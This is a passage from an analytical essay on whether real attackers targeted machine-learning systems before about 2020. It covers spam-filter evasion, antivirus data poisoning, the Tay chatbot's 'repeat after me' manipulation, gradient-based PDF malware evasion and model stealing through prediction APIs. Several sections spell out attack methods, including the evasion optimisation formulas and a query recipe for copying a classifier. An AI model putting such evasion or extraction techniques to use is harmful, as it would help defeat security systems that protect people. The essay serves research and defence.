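Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, gives some idea of what regulation can do. Several of Bieringer and colleagues' participants mentioned it unprompted. But most of the 64 people in Boenisch and colleagues' survey who worked in the European Union said it had not changed how they built models. Others described changes, mostly to do with storing, encrypting and anonymizing data. Companies had responded to the law mainly where its requirements were clear, and several respondents didn't know how to apply the rest to a trained model. One wondered how to delete a person's data on request without keeping a record that linked the data to that person.

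These problems have persisted since the early surveys. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), standards are still inadequate, universities teach little about the subject, and the security of a machine learning system still depends largely on what its individual developers know.

Knowledge may not be enough either. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who had experience with language models and worked in security operations centres, the departments that watch for break-ins. They widely recommended safeguards such as running the models on the company's own computers, but their organizations had rarely adopted them. Many interviewees were still eager to use language models and cited pressure from competitors. The comparison is loose because they worried more about unreliable answers than about deliberate attacks.

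### Oversight or decision?

The interviews can partly test the organisational explanation against the practitioners' case. To decide that an attack is too unlikely to matter, someone has to know roughly what it involves. Only five of Kumar and colleagues' 28 organisations had a working knowledge of the subject, so by that standard most can't have made an informed decision.

But many people had reasons for dismissing the attacks. Seven of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One, who worked in healthcare, couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the model. Grosse and colleagues asked their 139 respondents why each attack was or wasn't relevant to them. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, which 14 people gave, was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. One respondent's company collected its data in its own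 clinical studies. Restricted access is a good reason to worry less about outsiders, although a dishonest employee could still poison the data.

Other reasons rested on mistakes. One of Mink and colleagues' participants, whose company let clients send inputs to its models over the internet, thought an attacker could use adversarial examples only after breaking deep into the company's systems. In fact, an attacker could have searched for them from outside, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did. Five of the replies to Grosse and colleagues about evasion discussed the quality of the training data, which evasion doesn't change. They had also included a nonsensical attack of their own invention, in which altered training data would delete a model before anyone had trained it. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it.

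The analyst who put phishing ahead of "futuristic" attacks was probably right about what would hurt the company that year, whether or not they could have explained an adversarial example. The organizational explanation accounts for why so few companies examined the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk was large.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Grosse and colleagues found that organizations had more protective measures if they had already suffered an incident, thought an attack likely, or had used machine learning for longer. Respondents who knew about adversarial machine learning also reported more measures. Knowledge may lead companies to protect themselves, or companies that face a real threat may hire people who know about it, while the others see no reason to. In the second case, the missing training and unassigned responsibility follow from a rough judgement about risk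 that managers made long before. A survey taken at a single time can't show which explanation is right, and many of the measures it counted, such as documentation and plans for incidents, are also useful against ordinary failures.

### After Code Red

Companies had also been slow to secure ordinary software. In July 2001, a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server software by exploiting an error in a single line of code that let an attacker overflow a memory buffer. According to Kumar and colleagues, in January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and had its developers work with security experts to fix every security bug they knew of. This led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for finding flaws before a product reaches customers.

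In 2002, when the first attacks on fingerprint readers and intrusion detectors appeared, Microsoft was still working out how to deal with ordinary bugs. This was a sensible priority. Wagner and Soto's intruder could also get in through a buffer overflow, so fixing those errors would have stopped many such intruders, with or without a detector that learns.

The new practices worked, but they took years to spread. Kumar and colleagues cite a 45 percent fall in reported vulnerabilities from Windows XP to its successor, Vista, and a 91 percent fall from the 2000 version of Microsoft's database software to the 2005 version. By 2020, 122 organizations used some form of these practices, including Google, IBM, Facebook and Netflix.

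Over the same period, the security industry built a shared system for handling flaws. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, for instance, it gets an identification number and a severity score out of ten. A security team can look up the number, check whether the company uses the affected version, and install the patch. Public catalogues describe how known attackers work, and standard formats let analysts reuse each other's methods of detecting them.

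Kumar and colleagues found almost none of this for learning systems. Nobody had agreed on how to score the severity of an attack on a model, what evidence to save after one, or how to tell whether a repaired model was safe. An analyst who read about a new attack had no way to scan the company's systems for the same weakness. These gaps may explain the neglect better than ignorance alone. A security team spends most of its day on numbered flaws with known fixes, and a paper proving that a whole class of classifiers is easy to evade doesn't give the team a flaw of that kind to work on.

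Code Red also caused a crisis that Microsoft could not ignore, and it exploited a fault that Microsoft knew how to correct. The researchers who attacked learning systems could not show companies a comparable crisis or a fault with a known fix. If a company had stopped work for two months in 2006 to secure its spam filter, its engineers could have added some useful checks, but they would have had no list of bugs to work through.

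### How far back the evidence goes

All these studies date from the end of the period. Kumar and colleagues published in early 2020, and Bieringer and colleagues knew of no earlier study that examined which attacks mattered in practice. Researchers had been publishing attacks for about 17 years before anyone systematically asked companies what they thought of the attacks.

Few participants in these studies could have spoken about the earlier years from experience. In Boenisch and colleagues' survey, 59 percent had worked with machine learning for only one to three years. Just two of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants had more than ten years' experience. In Grosse and colleagues' sample, about 6 percent worked for organizations that had used learning systems in production for more than five years, which means few of the others' employers had any in use before about 2017.

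Ignorance of these attacks was probably at least as common between 2002 and 2015, when there were fewer papers, courses and news stories. But some of the later causes can't have applied then. Companies couldn't have trusted TensorFlow too much before Google released it in 2015, and many ordinary companies had no machine learning systems to protect.

A 1992 survey by Loch and colleagues, cited by Grosse and colleagues, found a similar attitude outside machine learning. Managers who were introducing information systems ranked deliberate attacks below accidental failures, so managers may have underrated attackers whenever a technology was new. Attitudes to learning systems have begun to change. Two or three years after Kumar and colleagues' interviews, Grosse and colleagues could not confirm that practitioners still saw the attacks as futuristic.

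Direct evidence from the earlier years exists for large online services and sellers of security products, and it mostly contradicts the organisational explanation. Sophos, Google and Facebook had the knowledge and the people, and decided how to use them.

Microsoft researcher Christopher Meek was publishing attacks on spam filters in 2005. Fifteen years later, other Microsoft employees found that most of the organizations they visited had never learned how to protect a model. Some of those organizations rented machine learning services from companies like Microsoft and assumed the provider had secured the models.

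## Were real attackers already attacking learning systems?

Whether companies were right to wait depends largely on how often people attacked learning systems before about 2020. Practitioners thought attacks were rare, while academics could point to spammers who had been attacking such systems for years. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an attack.

A reasonable rule is to count an attack if it works because of what a system has learned, or is about to learn, from data. Adding "campus" to a share tip counts, because the word helps only against a filter that treats it as a sign of honest mail. When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, criminals used stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine it on Google's cloud computers. *Attacks against machine learning* (Elie Bursztein, 2018), an overview of Google's defences, describes how an anomaly detector picked up the unusual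 activity. This doesn't count, because the criminals were abusing a service that a learning system guarded, and nothing suggests that they tried to fool the detector.

A looser rule would count any deliberate deception of a product that contains a learning system, even if a different part of the product failed. A stricter rule would also require evidence that the attacker had studied the particular system and worked out what to change, as attackers in academic papers do.

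### Words and pictures in spam

Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. A misspelling such as "St4rt" would also get past a hand-written list of banned words, so it is weak evidence that the spammer had a learning filter in mind. Adding innocent words is stronger evidence, because it helps only if the filter counts some words in a message's favour, which filters like Graham's had learned to do. Lowd and Meek's experiments showed that by 2005 many spammers were adding random dictionary words.

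The evidence for both tricks is strong because anyone who received the messages could read them. But random words aren't evidence that the spammers had studied the filter closely.

Bursztein described a spammer who attacked Gmail's spam filter, which combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations. The spammer noticed that if an email contained the same attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. He therefore put a list of reputable web domains in an earlier one, where the filter would read it but the recipient wouldn't see it. It is unclear which part of the filter he hoped to fool, and Bursztein did not report how much of this spam got through.

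Image spam is a less clear case. In 2005, spammers began putting their text into pictures, which kept the words from reaching text filters. This didn't exploit anything a filter had learned, and hand-written rules would have failed in the same way, so it counts as an attack on a learning system only under the looser rule.

The random noise that spammers later added to the pictures does count as an attack on learning systems, because it confused the programs that turned pictures back into text, and such programs generally learn the shapes of letters from examples. The noise also helped spam get past blocklists, which stored a hash of each known spam image, a short code calculated from the file. That effect had nothing to do with learning, since changing a single pixel is enough to change an ordinary hash.

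Biggio and Roli found it ironic that the noise in image spam looked like that in CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out spammers' programs. Image spam eventually declined, but Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in 2022 that phishers had been using similar tricks against character recognition for decades.

### Harmless files that looked infected

By 2010 antivirus companies were receiving tens of thousands of suspicious files a day, too many for people to examine, so automated systems sorted most of them and wrote many of the signatures. The companies also looked at one another's verdicts, often through VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through many companies' scanners and shares the file and the results with them. Like Polygraph, the program that learned to recognize worms, these systems based their decisions on examples that an attacker could supply, though not all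 of them were learning systems in a narrow sense.

A German computer magazine tested how far a false malware detection would spread. It made a harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab to flag it as malware, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky Lab then repeated the test with 20 harmless files, flagged ten of them itself, and presented the results to journalists in January 2010. According to the company's own account, Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten files after ten days.

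Kaspersky Lab did this openly and gave the files to the journalists, so it was a demonstration, not an attack. The figure of 14 also exaggerates the copying. ESET, a rival, pointed out in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (WeLiveSecurity, 2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky Lab accepted that some products had probably flagged files because their general rules were too sensitive.

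ESET also noted that at least two products later flagged a trivial program that only displays "hello world", which someone had built with the same software and settings as the test files. If those products had generalized from the false examples, the demonstration had slightly poisoned them. The two companies soon settled their dispute and agreed in a joint note, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false verdicts could spread between companies and distort comparative tests.

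Dr.Web, another Russian company, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did.

Outside these experiments, a different laboratory, AV-Comparatives, noted in its *File Detection Test August 2010* that some of the data antivirus companies shared seemed "poisoned with lot of clean files" reported as common malware. Clean files can also get into such data by accident, so this alone is not evidence of an attacker.

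### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

The evidence of deliberate attacks is much better for the next few years. In November 2012, Kaspersky Lab's products wrongly flagged the gaming program Steam and two other popular programs. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Eugene Kaspersky (2015) wrote that someone had spent the months before submitting copies of these programs with malicious code added, through VirusTotal and similar channels. The company's system correctly stored several dozen of these copies as malicious, but it began to flag the real programs when their makers released updates.

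Suppose a scanner flags any unfamiliar file that shares at least 90 percent of its code with known malware. The genuine program shares nearly all its code with the doctored copy, but the scanner doesn't flag it because it is on a list of known clean files. An update to the program is not on that list yet, so the scanner flags it if it shares 95 percent of its code with the doctored copy.

Microsoft suffered a similar attack on 6 March 2013. The next day its antivirus software issued three wrong detections, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers, according to Jia and Batchelder (2013), two Microsoft employees. Customers called to complain that the software had quarantined code for their printers, and Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours.

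The conference slides *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) show that an attacker had put fragments of antivirus signatures into clean files. About 300 such files reached VirusTotal over five weeks through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Microsoft's system misclassified the files as disguised malware and generated a signature from their clean code, so the signature also matched the genuine program.

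From late April the attacker sent about 2,000 junk files. Some of Microsoft's signatures identified a file by a short checksum, and the attacker built junk files whose checksums matched those of other programs. A signature for one of these files would also have flagged a harmless game emulator. The weakness was conventional, and so was Microsoft's fix, which required a stronger hash to match as well. The March attack is the better example of poisoning, because it exploited how the system turned examples into signatures.

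Other companies had similar trouble. AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that waves of doctored files had arrived about four times a year for roughly four years, ending in early 2013. Avast found doctored network drivers in several language versions. There is little doubt that the attacks happened, because several competing companies reported them and Microsoft's slides included identifying codes for some of the files.

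It is much less clear who was responsible. In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab blamed the company. They said it had tricked rivals in this way on and off for more than ten years, and that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying his products. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that it had "never conducted any secret campaign" of this kind. Eugene Kaspersky called the accusations "complete nonsense" and said his company had been one of the victims.

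The accusation against Kaspersky Lab remains unproved. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident. Sharov, though a competitor, doubted that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked its rivals. Avast's chief operating officer had suspected malware writers of having fun at the industry's expense. At Microsoft, Dennis Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit, because he thought fixing the weakness mattered more.

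### Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and other offensive messages. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of the worst messages came from users telling Tay to "repeat after me", which made it repeat whatever came next. People often cite Tay as an example of poisoning because it was supposed to learn from its conversations, but repeating a message on command did not require learning.

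A blogger at Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the attack on Tay from discussions on the message board 4chan. Users there tried to provoke Tay for nearly six hours and got plenty of laughs, but saw no sign that they had changed it. Then someone stumbled on the command that made Tay repeat a user's words, and five minutes later another user posted instructions. The blogger first assumed that Tay had absorbed the repeated phrases, but withdrew the claim after finding no evidence that it used them again. The command looked like a hand-written rule that the developers had forgotten to remove, though the blogger had no access to Tay's code.

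Tay also made offensive remarks without the command. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A later account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, attributes this reply to what the trolls had taught Tay. But Microsoft had also trained Tay on public data before the launch, and the reply could be a clumsy combination of phrases from that data.

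Microsoft could presumably settle the matter from its logs. The blogger quoted the owner of a much smaller chatbot that had turned racist within a day or two. The owner had used the logs to trace the change to one abusive user. This is only an anonymous comment, but if it is true, the smaller chatbot is a clearer case of poisoning than Tay. The public evidence shows that Tay was certainly abused under the looser rule, but it doesn't prove that anyone attacked what Tay had learned.

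### Spam reported as "not spam"

The attacks on Gmail fit the rule best. Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to accept it. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Mislabeling messages could help these spammers only if the filter learned from the labels.

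This is brief, first-hand evidence from the company that could see the reports, but Bursztein did not name the groups or say whether they succeeded. To limit the damage, he recommended a simple cap on how many training examples each user can contribute. If 2,000 fake accounts each report 500 messages, they supply a million false labels, but with a cap of five per account, they supply only 10,000. He also advised comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic before relying on it.

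In another of his examples, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking. They abused a feedback system, but he doesn't show that a classifier learned the wrong thing from the ratings, so this example counts only under the looser rule.

### How the count changes

The table applies all three rules to the main cases. The strictest rule counts a case only if the attacker also exploited what the system had learned.

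| Case | Deceived or tried to deceive the product | Exploited learning | Attacker had also studied the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words in spam | Yes | Sometimes | No evidence |
| Innocent words in spam | Yes | Yes | Little evidence |
| Hidden list of reputable domains | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Spam text in a picture | Yes | No | No |
| Noise added to the picture | Yes | Yes | Little evidence |
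| Doctored clean files | Yes | Yes, if writing signatures from examples is learning | Yes |
| Tay | Yes | Unproven | No |
| False "not spam" reports | Yes | Yes | Little evidence |

Practitioners were right that attackers seldom worked like the ones in academic papers. At most two of these cases pass the strictest test, and neither is known to have involved calculating gradients. But people had been exploiting what filters learn since the early 2000s, as academics said. The middle test is the most useful for a company deciding whether to protect itself, because a crude attack that works can do as much damage as a clever one.

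All the victims either sold security products or ran large online services. The public record up to 2020 has almost nothing about attacks on ordinary companies that use machine learning.

### Attacks that practitioners remembered

The survey by Grosse and colleagues offers some evidence on those companies. Of its 139 respondents, 24 (17.3 percent) said they had experienced a circumvention of an AI system, but their descriptions of what happened suggest that the real number is much lower.

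| What the respondent described | People |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary attack, such as stealing computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Even the five reported attacks on learning systems (3.6 percent of respondents) are doubtful. Two of the three evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents weren't sure that anyone had caused them deliberately. The third involved job seekers who sent spam to find out what worked. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. The other was quite unlike anything in the early papers, because it involved workers who stalled or sabotaged the labeling of training data for fear that automation would replace them.

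The figure of five could also be too low. Some of the nine unclear replies may have been about attacks on models, and a respondent who answered "no" may have missed one. Elsewhere in the survey, one person described users who tried different comments to learn what set off an abuse filter and then shared the results. Lowd and Meek had analysed a similar trial-and-error search.

Grosse and colleagues also found that neither a company's size, its field nor its experience with machine learning predicted which respondents had experienced a circumvention. But with only 24 cases, many of which were not attacks on models, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

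### Rare, or unnoticed?

The record is thin either because there were few attacks or because few of them became public. A simple formula shows why the number of known cases can't distinguish these explanations:

known attacks = attacks × share noticed × share published

Ten known attacks could mean there were 20 in total, if companies noticed half and published all they noticed, or 1,000, if they noticed a tenth and published a tenth of those.

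There are good reasons to think the shares were small. Most of the attacks in the record were easy to notice. Spam reached people's inboxes, Tay insulted people in public, and Microsoft's customers complained about their printers. But a fraudulent payment that gets past a classifier looks like any other payment. Even false alarms can be ambiguous. Security executives told Reuters that the damage from the doctored files was hard to assess because antivirus products flag clean files for many reasons.

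Companies also had reasons to keep quiet. An antivirus company that admits it quarantined its customers' printer software may lose customers, and a description of a successful attack can help the next attacker. Bursztein advised companies to give attackers as little information as possible. In October 2013 leading antivirus companies met privately at a conference in Berlin to discuss the doctored files. Microsoft did describe the attacks publicly at the conference, but it needed its competitors' help to stop them. A bank with a poisoned fraud model would have had less to gain from telling anyone.

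On the other hand, security companies profit from publicizing new threats because they can sell protection against them. If clever attacks on models had been common, some of these companies would probably have reported them. Google and Facebook also watched their systems closely and mostly reported crude methods, which fits the practitioners' explanation.

Attacks on spam filters and antivirus products were clearly not rare. Sophisticated attacks on large online services probably were. We don't know how common attacks were at ordinary companies, because a company that doesn't look for attacks can't treat a lack of known incidents as evidence that there were none.

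### Evidence that would settle it

A company could start by checking a random sample of the inputs its system confidently accepted, which Apruzzese and colleagues did not examine in their search for disguised phishing pages. If analysts examined 3,000 accepted pages and found no disguised phishing pages, they could be 95 percent confident that the true share was below about one in 1,000, because

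0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even that would allow up to 300 such pages in a month with 300,000 accepted pages, and it assumes that the analysts recognize disguised pages.

Logs would help to distinguish attacks from accidents, because an attacker searching for a weak point usually sends a series of similar inputs, unless they practised on a private copy of the model. To find such a series, a company has to keep the inputs, the classifier's scores and the accounts that sent the inputs. To check for poisoning, it needs to know where each training example came from, so that it can retrain without a suspicious source and see what changes.

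Even good records may not be enough to identify an attack. After the attacks of 2013, Microsoft knew what to look for and searched three months of data for signs that someone had used its products as a weapon. Batchelder and Jia reported six suspicious events but "nothing conclusive".

Confidential reports to a neutral organization would show how many attacks companies know about but don't disclose. Finding out how attackers chose their methods is harder. Apruzzese and colleagues thought that the only way to be certain whether an attacker had used gradients was to ask them, although forensic methods might eventually help.

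The next best evidence would come from criminals' own tools. By 2018 underground services were testing malicious files against all the main antivirus products and disguising them until none raised an alarm, and the work sometimes came with a warranty. Criminals were therefore willing to pay for systematic evasion. But antivirus products combine signatures, hand-written rules and classifiers, and without a service's code and records it is not possible to tell which of these its customers were paying to get past.

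## Did attacks shown in the laboratory work on real products?

Criminals were more likely to use the researchers' attacks if those attacks worked on real products. The researchers had mostly tested them on classifiers they had trained themselves, often simple ones that add up weights. A company could hope that a more complex model would withstand the attacks, or that the rest of its product would catch whatever the model missed.

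### A detector that seemed almost immune

PDF files can carry code that exploits a flaw in the program that opens them. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) described a detector that looks at how the parts of a file are nested. It used 6,087 features, each marking whether a particular chain of nested parts was present. In one test it caught 99.9 percent of 38,207 malicious files, more than any of the 43 antivirus programs compared, although those programs could only scan the files without running them.

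Šrndić and Laskov then attacked their own detector. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector but could only add harmless content, because removing parts of a malicious file might break it. They tried the attack on a linear version, which adds up feature weights like the toy spam filter, and on a nonlinear version. The nonlinear version classifies a file by its similarity to training examples, so the effect of adding one feature depends on all the others.

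The researchers picked the file that the detector rated most likely to be harmless and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. The linear version then caught only about half of them. The nonlinear version missed 30 files, compared with 28 before the attack. The paper gives this increase as 0.025 percent, but two files in 5,000 is 0.04 percent.

Šrndić and Laskov called the nonlinear version "almost immune" and suggested that the classifiers people find hardest to interpret may also be the hardest to evade. They admitted they had no mathematical explanation for the result. They also tried only one strong disguise on the nonlinear version, so a better search might have found others.

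A ten-week trial in the same paper, however, revealed gaps in the detector that the copying attack had not. In one week of October 2012, 1,842 malicious files with identical structure turned up, probably from one automated source, and the nonlinear version missed them all. Nobody seems to have been targeting this detector. It caught such files after it had retrained on them.

### Following the gradient

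Later in 2013, Šrndić and Laskov helped to find a better search. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they co-wrote, stated the attacker's problem as

x* = argmin g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰

Here x⁰ lists how many times each of about 100 keywords occurs in the original malicious file, and x lists the same counts for the altered file. The classifier's score, g, is positive for files it considers malicious. The attacker wants the lowest possible score, but can add at most d_max keywords and, because x ≥ x⁰, can't remove any. Biggio and colleagues aimed for the lowest score rather than any score below zero because a defender could catch a file that barely passes by moving the threshold slightly.

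They searched for x* by following the gradient, which shows how much a small increase in each keyword would change the score. In a linear classifier the gradient is the list of weights, so the best keyword to add stays the same until it reaches its limit. In a nonlinear classifier the best keyword changes as the search proceeds.

Suppose a detector counts two keywords typical of harmless files, a and b, and gives each file the score 12 − a × b. A malicious file with a = 1 and b = 2 scores 10. Adding an a lowers the score by 2 and adding a b lowers it by only 1, so the attacker adds an a, and then another. The score is now 6, and adding a b would lower it by 3, while adding an a would lower it by only 2. If the attacker keeps checking which keyword lowers the score more, five additions in all bring it to −4. Adding only b's would have taken 11 to get below zero.

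Following the gradient can fail where the score is almost flat, because no small change then seems to help. This happened with neural networks, which at first looked much more robust than the other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues therefore changed what the attacker minimizes:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The new term rewards resemblance to known harmless files xᵢ. Here k is large when x is close to one of them, h determines what counts as close, n is the number of files, and λ sets how much the resemblance matters. With this term, the attack got past the neural networks far more often, which showed that much of their apparent robustness had come from a weakness in the search.

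The tests used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, with each classifier set to block 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past the linear classifier. Getting past the nonlinear version took more keywords but was still possible. An attacker without inside knowledge did only slightly worse by collecting 100 files, running them through the target classifier to get labels, and developing the attack on a substitute classifier trained on those labels.

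*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks using PDF files, credits Biggio and colleagues with showing for the first time that nonlinear malware detectors can be evaded, contrary to the earlier report. But they attacked a different detector from the one in that report. Theirs counted keywords instead of examining nested structure, and it learned from far fewer files. Their result still refuted the general hope that a model would be safe just because it was nonlinear.

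### An attack on a public service

PDFrate was a research system, not a commercial product, but anyone could upload a PDF to its website and get a score for how likely the file was to be malicious. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, attacked it as outsiders. They knew 135 of PDFrate's 202 features from its published description and could change 68, half of which they could only increase.

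They took 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data, which made evasion harder, and added content that PDF readers ignore. They prepared the files on their own computers and submitted only the finished versions to PDFrate. A separate analysis service confirmed that the files were still malicious.

Before the attack, all but three files scored 100 percent. Afterwards the median score was between 28 and 42 percent, depending on the method and on what the attacker knew. Knowing the training data and the type of classifier helped the attacker little. Even when the attacker knew neither, the gradient method brought the median down to about a third.

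The study also shows that an attack that works in simulation can fail with real files. PDFrate's makers had simulated an attack by changing the numbers that describe a file. When Šrndić and Laskov built actual files for the same attack, it hardly worked, because changing one feature also changed others. For instance, a longer author name makes the file longer and shifts the positions of later parts. Their own attacks succeeded despite this problem, so PDFrate is good evidence that evasion can work outside the laboratory, though it is only one system and had no further layers of defence.

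### The same weakness in pictures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were not trying to get anything past a security product. They wanted to understand deep networks, and asked how little they would have to change a picture x to make a network give it a chosen wrong label l:

minimize ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The change is r, and the last condition keeps all m pixel values within their normal range. The researchers found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. In one demonstration, the network labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

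Random noise did much less harm than calculated changes. One network still recognized about half of a set of handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. It recognized none of the digits altered by calculation, although these looked almost normal. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on different examples. The share that did ranged from 2 to 87 percent between pairs of digit classifiers trained on the same data. An attacker who can't see inside a product may therefore be able to develop an attack on a different network.

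Much of this was familiar to people who had worked on spam and malware. Biggio and Roli date the wide attention from the paper's publication in 2014, and it probably drew that attention more for its subject than its method. Deep networks had recently become the best systems for recognizing images and speech, and many more people worked on them than on PDF malware. People expect criminals to disguise malware, but few expected a network to mistake a clear photograph for an ostrich. The paper also had co-authors at Google and Facebook, so companies building these networks almost certainly knew about it.

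### Copying a model through its answers

By 2016 several companies offered machine learning as an online service. Customers uploaded data, the service trained a model, and users then sent it inputs and got back predictions. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a user could often reconstruct the model from these predictions. (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.)

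Their simplest attack exploits the confidence scores that services returned along with each answer. In logistic regression, a common type of model, the confidence is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)), which means ln[p / (1 − p)] = w·x + β

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and the constant β. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover the whole model. Suppose the toy spam filter reported a probability of this kind. A message containing only "campus" would get 0.018, and ln(0.018/0.982) is about −4, which is the word's weight. Eight queries, one for each of the seven words and one empty message, would be enough to copy the filter.

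Copying decision trees, which classify inputs by a series of questions, required a different method that used the confidence scores to tell the branches apart. The table shows attacks that produced copies that agreed with the original on every input tested.

| Service | Type of model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, census data | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
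| BigML | Decision tree, credit data | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree, food survey | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

Tramèr and colleagues trained the target models in their own accounts, so they took nothing from a real customer. If a service returned only labels, an extension of Lowd and Meek's search could still copy the model, but it could take up to 100 times as many queries.

According to Quartz's *Stealing an AI algorithm and its underlying data*, the researchers copied some simple models with 41 queries, while neural networks took 108,200 on average. At the lowest price Google allowed, 50 cents per 1,000 queries, copying a neural network would have cost about $54. Google and Amazon told the researchers that the findings were "interesting".

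BigML replied at length in a blog post, *Hype or Reality?* (atakancetinsoy, 2016). Its best argument was that nobody was exposed, because customers could already download their own models and only the researchers were offering hidden models to others on the service. This was a good reason not to treat the attack as an emergency, but BigML had built the feature that would make customers vulnerable if they began to use it.

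The post also called the result obvious, since anyone who looks up enough ticket prices can imitate an airline's pricing. Digital Persona had said much the same about fake fingers in 2002. Thomas Ristenpart, one of the researchers, agreed that the attack was obvious in hindsight, but its obviousness made it easier for others to repeat. BigML added that complex models are harder to copy, which the researchers' results support. It also said it could detect and slow down a systematic search, but it reported no test of that defence, and a thousand queries may not look unusual on a service built to answer them.

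Finally, BigML compared the attack to software piracy, which society mostly leaves to the law. Relying on the law is reasonable if the thief wants to avoid paying for predictions. But Tramèr and colleagues had also warned that criminals could use a copied model to practise evading a spam or malware detector, and intellectual property law is unlikely to deter someone who already distributes malware.

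### Altered stop signs

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that attacks on road signs would fail because a sign, unlike a picture on a screen, looks different as a car approaches it. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool a detector, printed them and photographed the prints from two distances. At half a metre, the detector recognized 65 percent of unaltered prints but only 29 percent of those with one of the strongest alterations. At 1.5 metres the figures were 28 and 27 percent, so the attack had almost no effect.

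Lu and colleagues suggested that altered objects might be a curiosity with little practical impact. The paper's title overstated their results. In another part of the experiment, they altered signs to fool a classifier, and one alteration worked better from farther away, reducing recognition at 1.5 metres from 30 to 7 percent, or from about nine signs in 30 to two. They had also tested only existing methods, which weren't designed to make an alteration work from many distances.

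In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to fool a classifier. The classifier misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving vehicle.

In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two common detectors on the pictures and videos from Eykholt and colleagues, and both recognized the altered signs about as well as normal ones. A classifier labels a picture of a sign, but a car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in a larger scene. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each picture closely around the sign and resized it, which removed much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector rarely draws such an exact box,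 so an altered pattern has to work at many positions within the box.

This was a fair criticism of how far the sticker experiment applied to cars. Lu and colleagues said clearly that detectors might not be immune, but wrote that there was no evidence yet of a pattern that could fool one. Two months later, they fooled the same two detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), including with physical objects, though they had to make large changes. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) addressed the same problem the same month.

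The dispute lasted five months, and people who remembered only the title of the first paper would have drawn the wrong conclusion. However, none of the papers tested a complete car, and Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could knock the sign over instead.

### What outsiders can find out

In 2019, researchers attacked two security products using only the access that a customer or a correspondent might have. This addressed a common objection from companies, that researchers assume attackers have too much access.

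In July of that year, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass the antivirus product of Cylance, a BlackBerry company that advertised its use of AI. Skylight studied a copy of the product and found that it treated files resembling a certain video game unusually favorably, apparently to avoid false alarms. As with adding "campus" to a share tip, adding text from the game to malware was often enough to make the product accept it, and the malware still ran as before. Skylight reported that this worked on nearly 90 percent of 384 malicious files.

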